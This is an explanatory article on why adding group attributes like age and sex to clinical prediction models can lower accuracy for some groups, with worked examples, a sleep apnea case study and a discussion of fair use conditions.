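# Why adding group membership to a prediction model can make it less accurate for some groups

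## Predicting with and without group membership

A prediction model is a rule that turns facts about a person into a guess about something not yet known, such as whether a patient has a disease, a borrower will default, or a student will enroll. Developers usually find the rule by machine learning, in which a computer searches a set of candidate rules for the one that best fits past cases. The facts often include a group attribute, a category such as sex or age band. SAPS II, a score that estimates a patient's risk of dying in intensive care, has an entry for AIDS. The Denver HIV Risk Score includes sexual practices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets American lenders consider an applicant's age, within limits.

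Heart disease follows different patterns in men and women, and cardiovascular risk models often predict better once they include sex, as Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*. But a group attribute can improve a model's predictions overall and still make them worse for some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023) showed in *When Personalization Harms Performance* that this happens in clinical prediction. In one sleep apnea model, using the age and sex that patients disclosed lowered the overall error but raised the error for two of six groups.

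### Two models and the gain of a group

A hypothetical clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments so that it can phone them beforehand. It has records on 1,000 past patients. Each record contains features x (distance from the clinic, days since booking, earlier missed visits), an outcome y (whether the patient came) and a group g (the patient's age band). There are 900 patients aged 30 or over and 100 under 30.

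The clinic can train two models on these records. The generic model, h₀(x), uses only the features. The personalized model, h(x, g), uses the features and the age band. "Personalized" is the usual term, although the model only sorts people into categories. Both models are trained by empirical risk minimization. The developer chooses a class of candidate models, such as all rules that add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. The computer then selects the candidate with the lowest average loss on the training data. A loss measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

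Write R(h) for a model's average loss over everybody and R_g(h) for its average loss over the members of group g. If the average runs over the training data, it is the training error. If it runs over the whole population that the model will serve, it is the true error, which is what patients care about and which the clinic can only estimate. The gain of group g is the difference

Δ_g = R_g(h₀) − R_g(h),

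the group's error under the generic model minus its error under the personalized one. A negative gain is a loss to the group. Cornelis and colleagues use the same difference, which they take from earlier work by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and they sum up a model by the smallest gain that any group receives. That number turns negative as soon as one group loses.

Now suppose the clinic's generic model is wrong for 20% of patients in both age bands, while the personalized model is wrong for 18% of older patients and 25% of younger ones. Errors fall from 180 to 162 in the older group and rise from 20 to 25 in the younger group. The total falls from 200 to 187, which lowers the overall error rate from 20% to 18.7%. If the clinic looks only at that rate, it will conclude that asking for age was a good idea.

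The general rule behind this is short. Everybody belongs to exactly one group, so the overall error is the average of the group errors, weighted by size. With π_g for the share of people in group g,

R(h) = Σ π_g R_g(h), and likewise R(h₀) = Σ π_g R_g(h₀).

Subtract one from the other and the overall gain Δ is the size-weighted average of the group gains:

Δ = Σ π_g Δ_g, here 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−5) = 1.3 points.

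The overall gain can be positive even when some groups lose accuracy, and the smaller a group is, the more it can lose without making the overall gain negative. If everyone else gains a points on average, a group with share π can lose up to a(1 − π)/π points before the overall gain turns negative. For the under-30s that limit is 18 points. For a group that makes up 1% of patients it would be 198 points, which is more than an error rate can rise, so no amount of harm to that group could cancel the overall improvement. The identity holds for any measure that averages a loss over people. It fails for AUC, a common score for how well a model ranks patients by risk, because AUC compares pairs of people and some pairs include people from two different groups.

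### Why more information ought not to hurt

Suriyakumar and colleagues write that practitioners include race in clinical models because they believe it can only improve performance, and that people who answer sensitive questions expect a more accurate prediction in return. There is good reason for this belief. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) calls adding group identity to a model's inputs a "Blackwell improvement in information", a term from economics. Anyone who has both x and g can do everything that someone with only x could do, by ignoring g. A designer who is free to choose any rule therefore cannot end up worse off. But this argument covers only the designer's own objective, which may well be the overall error, so it needs another step to show that no group is made worse off.

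Suppose the designer has unlimited data, and so knows the true relation between features, group and outcome, and may use any rule at all. For every combination of x and g, let h\*(x, g) be the prediction with the lowest expected loss among people who have exactly those features and belong to that group. Compare it with any generic model h₀. At a given x and g, h₀ makes some prediction and h\* makes the best one, so the expected loss of h\* at that point is no higher. This is true at every x. Averaging over the features that occur in group g gives

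R_g(h\*) ≤ R_g(h₀),

and since g was arbitrary, the inequality holds for every group. Put the predictions meant for some other group, h\*(x, g′), in place of h₀(x), and the same steps show that no group would do better with another group's predictions.

Minimizing overall error leads to h\*. Overall error is a weighted sum of the groups' errors, and with unrestricted rules the choice for one group doesn't limit the choice for another, so the sum is lowest when each group's error is lowest. Liang and colleagues illustrate this for two groups by plotting every achievable pair of errors, with one group's error on each axis. When group identity is among the inputs, the achievable pairs fill a rectangle, and minimizing overall error leads to its lower left corner, where both groups have their lowest achievable error. Without group identity, that corner is often unachievable, and a designer has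 to accept more error for one group to reduce the other's.

In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied how much there is to gain by comparing the best single classifier that ignores the group with the best separate classifiers for two groups, again for a known distribution and unrestricted rules. By the same optimality argument, separate classifiers never harm either group in this setting. They help most when the two groups have similar feature distributions but people with the same features have different outcomes depending on their group. If the link between features and outcome is the same in both groups, g adds nothing. If the groups' features hardly overlap, g adds little, because x already reveals the group and a generic model can treat the groups differently without being given g.

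### A version for real training data

No clinic has unlimited data, and no training procedure searches through all possible rules. A result of Suriyakumar and colleagues, their Proposition 3, carries the guarantee over to a finite training set. The formula they print for its condition is hard to interpret, but the idea goes into words without much trouble. It takes three assumptions:

- The class of models lets training choose a predictor for each group independently of its choice for the others.
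- Every model that could have been the generic model is also available as the predictor for any one group.
- Training minimizes the same measure by which people will later judge the model.

Then no group has a higher training error under the personalized model than under the generic one.

Suppose the clinic's personalized model did come from such a class, and that it makes 162 errors on the older patients and 25 on the younger. A hybrid could keep its predictor for the older patients and use the generic model for the younger ones, on whom the generic model makes 20 errors. The assumptions guarantee that this hybrid is also in the class, and it makes 182 errors in total, compared with 187 for the personalized model. Training that picks the model with the fewest errors therefore could not have picked the personalized model. The same argument works if the hybrid uses another group's predictor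 instead of the generic model. So if the clinic finds its 5-point loss on the training data, one of the assumptions must be false.

Decoupled models, which are separate models that each learn from only one group's data, fit the description as long as each can take every form that the generic model can. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) had already observed in *Fairness without Harm* that decoupled classifiers are at least as accurate as a generic one for every group on the training data, provided that training minimizes the error rate itself. Neither result guarantees the same for new patients.

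A loss to some group therefore needs at least one departure from these ideal conditions. There are five to look for.

- A restricted class. The class may not allow each group its own best predictor. If the clinic adds a single 0/1 variable for age band to a linear model, the variable can raise or lower the score of every young patient, but it cannot make distance count for more among the young. When no model in the class can represent the true relation between inputs, group and outcome, statisticians speak of misspecification.
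- A choice made on overall error. Developers often settle something once for everybody, such as which of two medical tests the model will use, and they take the option with the lowest overall error. In the ideal case this criterion is harmless, because every group's predictor is free to vary. Here one decision binds all the groups, and the winning option can be a poor one for some of them.
- A surrogate loss. The error rate is awkward to minimize directly, so most methods minimize a smoother quantity in its place. Logistic regression, for one, penalizes predicted probabilities according to how far they are from the outcome. The swap argument then applies to the smooth quantity and leaves the mistakes that the clinic counts unprotected.
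- Too little data. Suriyakumar and colleagues construct a group with 60 positive and 65 negative cases in the training data. The personalized model predicts "negative" for the whole group, the generic model predicts "positive", and the group appears to gain, with 60 errors instead of 65. In the full population the group has 130 positive cases for every 120 negative ones, so the personalized model makes 130 errors and the generic model 120.
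- A population that differs from the training data. In another constructed example, 5 of a group's 30 training cases are positive, and a blanket "negative" is clearly the better guess. When the model goes into use, 30 of 55 are positive and the blanket "negative" is wrong more often than right.

Departing from these assumptions can make predictions less accurate for some groups, but many misspecified models still improve for every group when group membership is added. The proofs also assume that training finds the best model in the class. Training reliably does this for logistic regression, at least as measured by its surrogate loss, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks.

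### The fair use conditions

What may a group reasonably expect when a model uses its members' personal characteristics? Ustun and colleagues took their answer from medical ethics, with its principles of beneficence (do the best you can) and non-maleficence (do no harm). They asked that two conditions hold for every group. Write h_g for the personalized model's predictions when the group entry is g. Then the conditions are

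rationality: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g;

envy-freeness: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every pair of groups g and g′.

Rationality means that a group does at least as well with the personalized model as with the generic one. Envy-freeness means that it does at least as well with its own predictions as with those meant for any other group. A model can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, the clinic's young patients might have an error of 20% under the generic model, 18% under their own predictions and 15% under the predictions for older patients. The personalized model would then meet the rationality condition for them, because 18% is lower than 20%, but fail envy-freeness, because 15% is lower still.

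Suriyakumar and colleagues call rationality and envy-freeness together "fair use", after the copyright doctrine that lets people use protected material without the owner's permission. They link these conditions to people's incentive to answer a form honestly. If rationality fails for the under-30s, a young patient would get a more accurate prediction by leaving the age box blank, and if envy-freeness fails, by ticking the wrong box. In either case, the model gets the patient's true age group only because the patient cannot refuse to give it or does not know that a truthful answer makes the prediction less accurate.

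The idea of envy comes from economics, where a division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) applied it to groups and classifiers before Ustun and colleagues did. In that paper, a group prefers the classifier that gives it the larger share of beneficial outcomes, such as approved loans, whether or not those outcomes are correct. In their 2019 conditions, Ustun and colleagues instead assume that people want accuracy. That assumption suits diagnosis, where a false all-clear helps nobody, much better than lending, where an applicant would usually rather have the loan than an accurate refusal.

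The definition uses true errors, so a good result on the training data doesn't show that a model meets it. The error measure should be the one people care about, not a surrogate. The conditions apply to the most finely divided groups that the attributes define, such as women over 60, because a weighted average can hide a loss within a group just as it can within a population. For example, women as a whole can gain while older women lose. Checking the conditions requires one extra model, the generic one, and m comparisons for rationality plus m(m − 1) for envy-freeness, where m is the number of groups. Six groups therefore need 36 comparisons, each with a statistical test to rule out chance.

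Both conditions concern averages. Ustun and colleagues write that a majority of each group would prefer its assigned model under these conditions, which is a little too strong. When a group's error falls from 20% to 18%, most members get the same prediction from both models, and some get a worse one. A member who knows only the group's error rates has reason to prefer the personalized model, but may later have reason to regret it. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that fair use is not a guarantee for individuals, and they treat it as a minimum standard that can flag harm.

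### Why this differs from equal accuracy

In much of the research on fairness in machine learning, the goal is parity, which means that some quantity, often accuracy, is the same for every group. The fair use conditions compare each group's error with the error that group would have had under other predictions, not with the errors of other groups.

An example from Ustun and colleagues shows that requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off than separate models would. Groups A and B have 604 and 600 members, and two yes-or-no features sort each group into four equal cells. In every cell, one outcome is about twice as common as the other in A, and the reverse is true in B. Separate models give each group an error of about 33%. A single model without group membership must make the same prediction for both groups in each cell. Because A has four more members, the model predicts A's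 more common outcome every time, which gives A an error of 33% and B an error of 67%. The only way to make that model equally accurate for both groups is to have it predict A's more common outcome in two cells and B's in the other two. Both groups then have an error of 50%, which removes the gap but makes A worse off than before.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it "levelling down" when a method reaches parity by making the better-served group worse off. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can move some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from "low risk" to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also causes false alarms, which eventually become too many. If a gap remains, the developers can close it only by moving some white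 patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More of the white patients' cancers are then missed, and no Black patient is better off. Methods that maximize accuracy under a parity constraint tend to do this even when nobody intends it, because relabelling uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy less than raising one group all the way to the level of the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering the average detection rate of every group.

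In Liang and colleagues' rectangle, each group has its lowest achievable error at the lower left corner. Any move from there towards equal error raises the better-served group's error and leaves the other group's unchanged.

Some people would take that step. Liang and colleagues mention an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of subjects chose more equal allocations even though everyone received less. Ustun and colleagues accept parity as the right standard for hiring and sentencing, where treating groups differently can itself be wrong. Their argument concerns fields such as medicine, where a less accurate prediction for one patient does not help another.

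Later work still requires that no group do worse than under a baseline model, but the baseline varies. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) still tests for envy-freeness and rationality, and the baseline for rationality is a model that never used the group attribute. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, a comparison of methods for image classification, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) warn that parity alone can set off a "race to the bottom". They require that a fairness method leave no group with a higher error than it had under the original model, which was trained in the ordinary way before anyone tried to make it fairer.

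The two conditions set a minimum for each group's accuracy, but they don't limit the gap between groups. If one group gains 6 points and another gains 1, both conditions can hold while the gap grows. Ustun and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each of six groups in sleep apnea data. Their tests detected no violation of either condition, but the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups widened by 12.5 points.

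## Dummy variables for age and sex in a sleep apnea model

A linear model adds numbers, so a developer must first convert categories such as sex and age band into numbers. The usual method, one-hot encoding, gives each value of each attribute its own 0/1 variable, called a dummy variable, and training assigns each variable a weight. If the dummy variables are "young" and "female", a young woman's score includes both weights, but the model has no separate weight for young women.

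Whether this restriction matters depends on the data. Suriyakumar and colleagues constructed a small example in which the restriction makes every prediction for one group wrong, although the generic model made no mistakes on that group.

### Four groups that one sum cannot separate

The example has 101 people, and the only features are age band and sex. Everyone in a group has the same outcome. The last column gives each group's gain as a number of people.

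| Group | Positive cases | Negative cases | Generic prediction | Generic errors | One-hot prediction | One-hot errors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | negative | 0 | positive | 24 | −24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | negative | 25 | positive | 0 | 25 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | negative | 25 | positive | 0 | 25 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | negative | 0 | negative | 0 | 0 |
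| Everyone | 50 | 51 | | 50 | | 24 | 26 |

The generic model has no inputs that distinguish one person from another, so it must make the same prediction for everyone. There are 51 negative cases and 50 positive ones, so it predicts "negative" and makes 50 errors. The best linear model with one-hot encoding makes only 24 errors, but all of them are on young women.

It is easy to prove that no choice of weights gets all four groups right. Let the score be b for an older man, with u added for youth and v added for female sex. The model predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. To be right about the first three groups below, it needs

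older men: b ≤ 0

young men: b + u > 0

older women: b + v > 0.

Adding the conditions for young men and older women gives 2b + u + v > 0, and moving one b to the other side gives

b + u + v > −b ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is a young woman's score. If being young and being female each raise the score above zero on their own, they must also do so together, so the model has to predict "positive" for young women. The proof still works when the model has other features, such as weight or blood pressure. Among people with the same values for those features, they add the same amount to every score, and that amount can be included in b.

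The model must therefore misclassify at least one group, and because all members of a group have the same inputs here, it misclassifies the whole group. Misclassifying the smallest group, the 24 young women, produces the fewest errors. The weights b = −1, u = 2 and v = 2 do this. They give older men a score of −1, young men and older women a score of 1, and young women the highest score, 3, even though young women are always negative.

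The result depends on the group sizes as well as the pattern of outcomes. If there were 26 young women instead of 24, the model would make the fewest errors by misclassifying either the 25 young men or the 25 older women. The generic model already misclassified both of those groups, so no group's predictions would get worse. Two more young women in the data would have removed the harm, even though the model would be no better suited to the problem.

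The figure of 24 errors also depends on training that minimizes errors directly. Ordinary logistic regression with one-hot encoding makes 74 errors on the same 101 people, compared with 50 for the generic model. It gives probabilities of about 52.5% for young women, 49.6% for young men and older women, and 46.7% for older men, so a 50% cut-off misclassifies everyone except the older men. However, its average probability for young people exactly matches the actual share who are positive, 25 of 49, and its average for women is also exactly right. Comparing average probabilities with actual rates by age and then by sex would therefore not reveal the problem.

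### One variable for each combination

Intersectional encoding gives the model a 0/1 variable for each combination of attributes. The example has four groups, so the model gets four variables, and training can set each group's score independently. Scores of −1 for young women, 1 for young men, 1 for older women and −1 for older men put all 101 people on the correct side of zero.

Statisticians more often keep the two original dummy variables and add an interaction term, which is the product of "young" and "female". The product is 1 for young women and 0 for everybody else, so its weight changes only young women's score. With the weights above, an interaction weight of −4 lowers their score from 3 to −1. The two versions describe the same class of models.

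Suriyakumar and colleagues also conclude from their guarantee for training data that a developer who corrects a linear score for group membership should include a correction for every combination of group attributes. In this example, intersectional encoding is enough to satisfy the guarantee's assumptions because age and sex are the only features, so each group has its own predictor, which is a single number.

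The young women can also keep their correct predictions if they can opt out of the personalized model. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example with the age labels swapped, but lets people choose whether to report their group. Those who decline get the generic model's prediction. The group that loses under the personalized model declines, the two groups that gain report their age and sex, and the number of errors falls to zero. This combination is the hybrid from the proof of the training guarantee. One-hot encoding excludes it from the model class, but a developer can assemble it afterwards.

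### The apnea model on its training data

In obstructive sleep apnea, the upper airway repeatedly collapses during sleep. Most people who have it don't know, and a prediction model can help doctors decide whom to send for an overnight test. Ustun, Westover and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical prediction models for sleep apnea*, collected records of 1,922 patients who had taken that test at a hospital sleep laboratory. Suriyakumar and colleagues used data on 1,152 patients, with 26 features such as body mass index and other illnesses. They report that 23% of the patients had apnea, whereas in the 2016 data 77% had it and 23% did not. Somebody probably reversed the labels, which would not change an error rate.

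They trained a generic logistic regression and a personalized one with a one-hot encoding of sex and three age bands. The table shows the results on the training data. Its last column multiplies each gain by the group's size.

| Group | Patients | Generic error | Personalized error | Gain (points) | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 | about 5 fewer |
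| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 | about 1 more |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 | about 4 fewer |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 | about 1 fewer |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 | about 3 more |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 | about 5 fewer |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 | about 10 fewer |

Overall error fell by one point, but it rose for women over 60 and men under 30. Those two groups have 172 patients in total, and the model made four or five more errors on them. The overall improvement is also small, and about half of it comes from the 48 women under 30, who make up 4% of the patients.

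Even these counts are approximate. Eighteen errors among 48 women would be 37.5% and nineteen would be 39.6%, so the table's 38.1% cannot be a simple count divided by 48. Suriyakumar and colleagues adjusted the data before training to even out the outcomes across groups, which may explain the mismatch. The group sizes also add up to the full dataset, but they trained the models in their main experiments on only 80% of it. If the table comes from one of those models, the true counts are about a fifth smaller.

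### Which departure caused the losses

Accuracy falls for some groups even on the training data, which rules out too little data and a changed population as explanations. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't describe any choice between competing features in this model, so the remaining explanations are the restricted model class and the surrogate loss.

There is a medical reason to doubt the additive encoding. Apnea is more common in men, but Tzinas, Karkala and colleagues (2026) note in *Age and Sex Matter* that its prevalence in women rises after menopause to nearly the male level. In their study of 3,736 patients with confirmed apnea at a Greek sleep clinic, 49.6% of the women over 45 had the severe form, compared with 31.3% of the younger women. They used age as a stand-in for menopause. Because every patient had apnea, these percentages describe the severity of apnea rather than its prevalence.

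If the difference between men and women shrinks with age, a single weight for female sex will lower the scores of older women too much and those of young women too little. Fitting the age weights then corrects the average in each age band, which leaves the scores of young men too low and those of older men too high. The model therefore underestimates risk for older women and young men, the two groups that lost accuracy in the table. This may explain the lost accuracy, but the evidence is four or five errors, and underestimating someone's risk changes the prediction only if it moves the estimate below the cut-off.

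Suriyakumar and colleagues don't separate the effect of the encoding from that of the surrogate loss. A researcher could do so by training four versions of the personalized model, combining either one-hot or intersectional encoding with either logistic regression or direct minimization of the number of errors. Each version needs a generic model trained by the same method for comparison. If switching to intersectional encoding removes the drops in accuracy while the training method stays the same, the additive one-hot encoding was responsible. If switching to direct minimization removes them while the encoding stays the same, the surrogate loss was responsible. The drops might also remain after both changes, because all these models still give a feature such as body mass index the same weight in every group.

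Direct minimization is slow but practical for data of this size. SLIM, the method Ustun and colleagues used in 2016, searches for accurate scores with small whole-number weights and uses no surrogate loss. They limited each run to an hour.

A researcher could also run a quicker check on the existing models by computing the average surrogate loss for women over 60 under each one. If the loss fell while their errors rose, the problem is the surrogate, because training did improve the quantity it was minimizing for this group. If the loss rose, the model class must be too restrictive, because the training guarantee applies to whatever quantity training minimizes.

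### The same patients held out for testing

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested personalized models on the 20% of patients they had kept out of training. Adding age and sex with one-hot encoding gave an overall error of 34.2%, 1.0 point higher than the generic model's. The error did not fall for any group. It rose by 9.6 points in the worst-affected group, and the increase was statistically significant in four of the six groups.

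Intersectional encoding helped little. The overall error was 33.8%, still 0.7 points higher than the generic model's, and the largest loss to a group was 7.8 points. The number of groups with a significant loss fell from four to three. The same change removed every error in the constructed example, but there each group's outcome was completely determined and only the additive score caused errors. In the sleep apnea model, the new weights had to be estimated from few patients. For example, the training data would have included about 40 women under 30.

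The test results are also noisy. The test set was a fifth of the 1,152 patients, or about 230, so 1.0 point is two or three people, and the difference between the encodings is about one person. If the test set had the same mix of groups as the whole dataset, it contained about ten women and ten men under 30. One additional error in a group of ten raises its error rate by ten points. The generic model's error was also 20.4% on the training data but about 33% on the test data, which is odd because a logistic regression with 26 features and some 900 training patients should not overfit that badly. The researchers may have prepared the data differently for the two sets of figures.

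Joren and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 1,152 patients, again holding out a fifth of them, and found much smaller effects.

| Test results | Encoding | Personalized error | Overall gain (points) | Worst group gain (points) | Groups with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | one-hot | 34.2% | −1.0 | −9.6 | 4 of 6 |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | intersectional | 33.8% | −0.7 | −7.8 | 3 of 6 |
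| Joren and colleagues | one-hot | 29.1% | 0.1 | −1.1 | 1 of 6 |
| Joren and colleagues | intersectional | 29.3% | −0.1 | −0.8 | 1 of 6 |

In the rerun with one-hot encoding, men aged 30 to 60 were the one group that lost significantly. They are the largest group, and they had gained slightly in the training table. They lost at most 1.1 points, which is one patient if the test set had about 90 such men. A difference of one patient seems too small to be statistically significant. When Joren and colleagues let each group fall back on the generic model, the overall error fell from 29.1% to 28.9%, a difference of less than one patient.

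The apnea data are good evidence that one-hot encoding can raise a group's error in a real model while the overall training error falls. They don't reliably show which patients would be worse off in a clinic, because the groups whose error rose differed between the two analyses. Neither analysis gives much reason to add age and sex this way, since the largest overall gain on test data was 0.1 points.

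### Why developers keep adding points

Many clinical prediction models are sums of points that a doctor can work out by hand. STOP-Bang, a common screening questionnaire for sleep apnea, has eight yes-or-no items and gives one point for each "yes". Being over 50 is one item and being male is another, so a man gets the same point for his sex at 30 as at 70. Tzinas and colleagues found STOP-Bang the most consistent of the three questionnaires they compared, but it did worse in patients aged 75 to 90. *Reduced diagnostic accuracy of screening questionnaires in older psychiatric patients* (2026) describes a version for older patients, STOP-B28, which leaves out both the age and the sex item. A separate score for one age band can treat sex differently from the score for everyone else, which a single sum of points cannot do.

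The shorter of the scores that Ustun and colleagues published in 2016 shows how much an additive term can matter. It predicts apnea when the total is above 1:

- age 60 or over: 4 points
- high blood pressure: 4 points
- body mass index of 30 or more: 2 points
- body mass index of 40 or more: another 2 points
- female: minus 6 points

For a man, any one of the first three items is enough. A woman starts six points lower and needs two out of being 60 or over, having high blood pressure, and having a body mass index of at least 40. The deduction is the same at 35 as at 65. A woman over 60 with no other risk factor scores −2, two points less than a man of 40 with none, although the difference in risk between the sexes narrows at about her age. A model without age or sex would give both the same score.

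Such scores appeal to doctors because they can add the points without a computer and see how much each item contributes. Logistic regression shares these advantages because its weights convert easily into points. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (2026) covers 18 models and finds that logistic regression was the most common method, partly for these reasons.

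An additive model also needs fewer weights. Two sexes, three age bands, two HIV statuses and four racial categories make 48 combinations. Intersectional encoding needs a weight for each combination, while one-hot encoding needs only eight weights in total, including the constant. Joren and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and that some groups soon become too small to train a model on or to measure their gain.

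Some developers check whether the additive form fits by adding interaction terms and seeing whether the model improves. *Identifying past-year self-reported suicidality in outpatients with somatic symptom disorder* (2026) compared its model with and without five interactions chosen in advance, including one between sex and a depression score. *Improving early prediction for adverse dengue outcomes* (2026) tested for interactions between predictors before building its models. But papers that report this check don't show how many other developers skipped it.

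Researchers who test for an interaction may still leave it out of the model. *Family planning service receipt during facility visits in Ethiopia* (2026) reports strong evidence that the effect of earlier contact with a health worker differed by region (p < 0.001). The researchers still left the interaction out because some combinations of region and contact had very few people and the estimates were unstable. In *Clinical History, Spirometry, and CT Features Can Predict Dyspnea in Smokers* (2026), the researchers tried interactions between the severity of lung disease and other predictors of breathlessness, but dropped them because the model's AUC (0.850 on test patients) was no better with them. Comparing AUCs is a sensible way to choose the better model overall, but it doesn't show how the predictions for each group changed.

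## A separate intercept for each group but one shared slope

Intersectional encoding lets a model set a separate level of risk for young women, but every other feature keeps one weight for everybody. In the apnea models, a high body mass index adds exactly as much to a young woman's score as to an older man's. With one feature x and a numerical outcome, a model of this kind has the form

ŷ = a_g + b·x,

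where ŷ is the prediction, a_g is the intercept (starting level) of group g, and b is a slope that all groups share. The generic model has a single intercept too: ŷ = a + b·x. With more features there are more slopes, but each is still the same for everybody.

If the slope b stayed at its value in the generic model, separate intercepts could only reduce a group's squared error. But training refits the slope together with the intercepts, and the new slope can increase a group's error by more than the group's own intercept reduces it.

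### Six people in three groups

Six people are enough to show this. The errors in the table are sums of squared differences between prediction and outcome.

| Group | Points (x, y) | Generic line | Own intercepts, shared slope | Gain | Own intercepts and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, −2), (−2, −4) | 7.20 | 0.89 | 6.31 | 0 |
| B | (−1, −1), (1, 1) | 0.07 | 3.56 | −3.48 | 0 |
| C | (2, 4), (4, 2) | 7.20 | 0.89 | 6.31 | 0 |
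| Everyone | | 14.48 | 5.33 | 9.14 | 0 |

Both x and y average zero, so the generic line passes through the origin. Its slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 34/42, or 17/21. The line nearly passes through B's two points and misses the other four.

With separate intercepts, the best shared slope is −1/3 and the intercepts are −4 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C. The total error falls by almost two thirds, but B's error rises to 49 times what it was. The model now gets the direction of the relation wrong for B, predicting 1/3 where the outcome is −1 and −1/3 where the outcome is 1.

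The restricted class is the only possible cause of B's higher error. Training minimizes the same squared error that the table reports, on the same six people, and there was no choice between features. Using the generic line for B and the new lines for A and C would give a total error of only 1.85, but that requires two different slopes, and the class allows one.

If each group also has its own slope, the lines −6 − x, x and 6 − x pass through all six points, so the shared slope caused B's loss of accuracy. This fit is not evidence that the lines would predict well for new people, because each group has only two points and a line can always pass through two points.

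### Why the slope changed direction

Let S_g be the spread of x within group g, meaning the sum of squared distances from the group's average x. It is 2 in each group here. Let b_g be the slope that fits group g best on its own: −1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. When every group has its own intercept, the best shared slope is the average of these slopes, weighted by spread:

b = Σ S_g b_g / Σ S_g = (2 × (−1) + 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1)) / 6 = −1/3.

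The generic line has to account for the differences between the groups as well. The group averages are (−3, −3), (0, 0) and (3, 3), which lie on a line of slope 1. If each person's x is replaced by the group average, the spread is 36, six times the total spread within groups. The generic slope combines the two patterns:

b₀ = (36 × 1 + 6 × (−1/3)) / 42 = 17/21.

The separate intercepts account for the differences between groups, so the part with weight 36 no longer affects the slope. Training then fits the slope to the pattern within groups, where A and C outweigh B by two to one.

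B had done well under the generic line because the trend between the groups happened to match the trend within B, so adding separate intercepts would increase B's error even if B were the majority. If there were ten copies of each person in B, B would have 20 of the 24 people. The generic slope would be 13/15 and the shared slope with separate intercepts would be 2/3, while B's own slope would still be 1. B's error with separate intercepts would be 6.25 times its error under the generic line.

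For one feature and least squares, a group's gain on the training data has an exact formula. Write n_g for the number of people in the group and m_g for the distance by which the generic line misses the group's average outcome at its average x. The gain in summed squared error is then

S_g [(b₀ − b_g)² − (b − b_g)²] + n_g m_g².

The last term is the group's gain from having its own intercept, and it is never negative. The first term is negative when the refitted slope is further from the group's own slope than the generic slope is. For A, the first term is 5.66 and the last is 0.65. For B, they are −3.48 and 0, because the generic line already predicted B's average exactly. So the group most at risk is one whose average the generic model already predicts well, but whose outcome responds to the feature differently from other groups' outcomes.

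The six points are also an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The trend is upward across all six people but downward in A and C. The standard remedy, adding group membership to the regression, produces a downward shared slope, which is the right direction for A and C but the wrong one for B.

### The same mechanism in classification

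Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no outcome and three groups, each containing one positive and one negative case. The best classifier computes a weighted sum of two features, adds an intercept for the person's group and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero. Groups A and C need the same feature weights, while B needs different ones. Training with a dummy variable for each group produces three intercepts but only one set of weights. Those weights suit A and C, so their predictions improve while B's get worse.

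An example with a single feature reproduces this. Group A has a positive case at −4 and a negative one at −2. Group C has a positive case at 2 and a negative one at 4. Group B has the reverse order and a wider gap, with a negative case at −5 and a positive one at 5. The best generic rule, "positive above 0", gets B right and makes one error in each of the other groups. No single cut-off makes fewer than two errors in total.

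Separate intercepts give each group its own cut-off, but the shared slope means that positive predictions must fall on the same side of the cut-off in every group. The trained model predicts positive below the cut-off, which is −3 for A and 3 for C, and makes no errors in either group. With this rule, even the best cut-off for B misclassifies one of its two people. Total errors fall from two to one, but B's error rate rises from 0 to 50%.

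Intersectional encoding can't help here, because there is only one group attribute and every group already has its own variable. The model lacks interactions between the group and the features, such as the product of "member of B" and x. Adding all of them gives ŷ = a_g + b_g·x, where each group has its own slope. With 20 features and six groups, this raises the number of weights from 26 to 126, and a small group may not have enough data to estimate its 21.

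### The cost of coupling

How much accuracy can a population lose because its groups must share one model? Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, answered this for several classes of models. They call a model coupled if it serves all groups, even when group membership is one of its inputs. The alternative is to pick a separate model for each group from the same class. For a class C and a population D, write L_D for the average loss. The cost of coupling is

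max over D of [ min L_D(one model from C for everybody) − min L_D(one model from C for each group) ].

The definition takes the lowest loss possible with one model minus the lowest loss possible with separate models, for the population in which this difference is largest. It assumes that the population is known, so it leaves out the difficulty of training separate models on little data.

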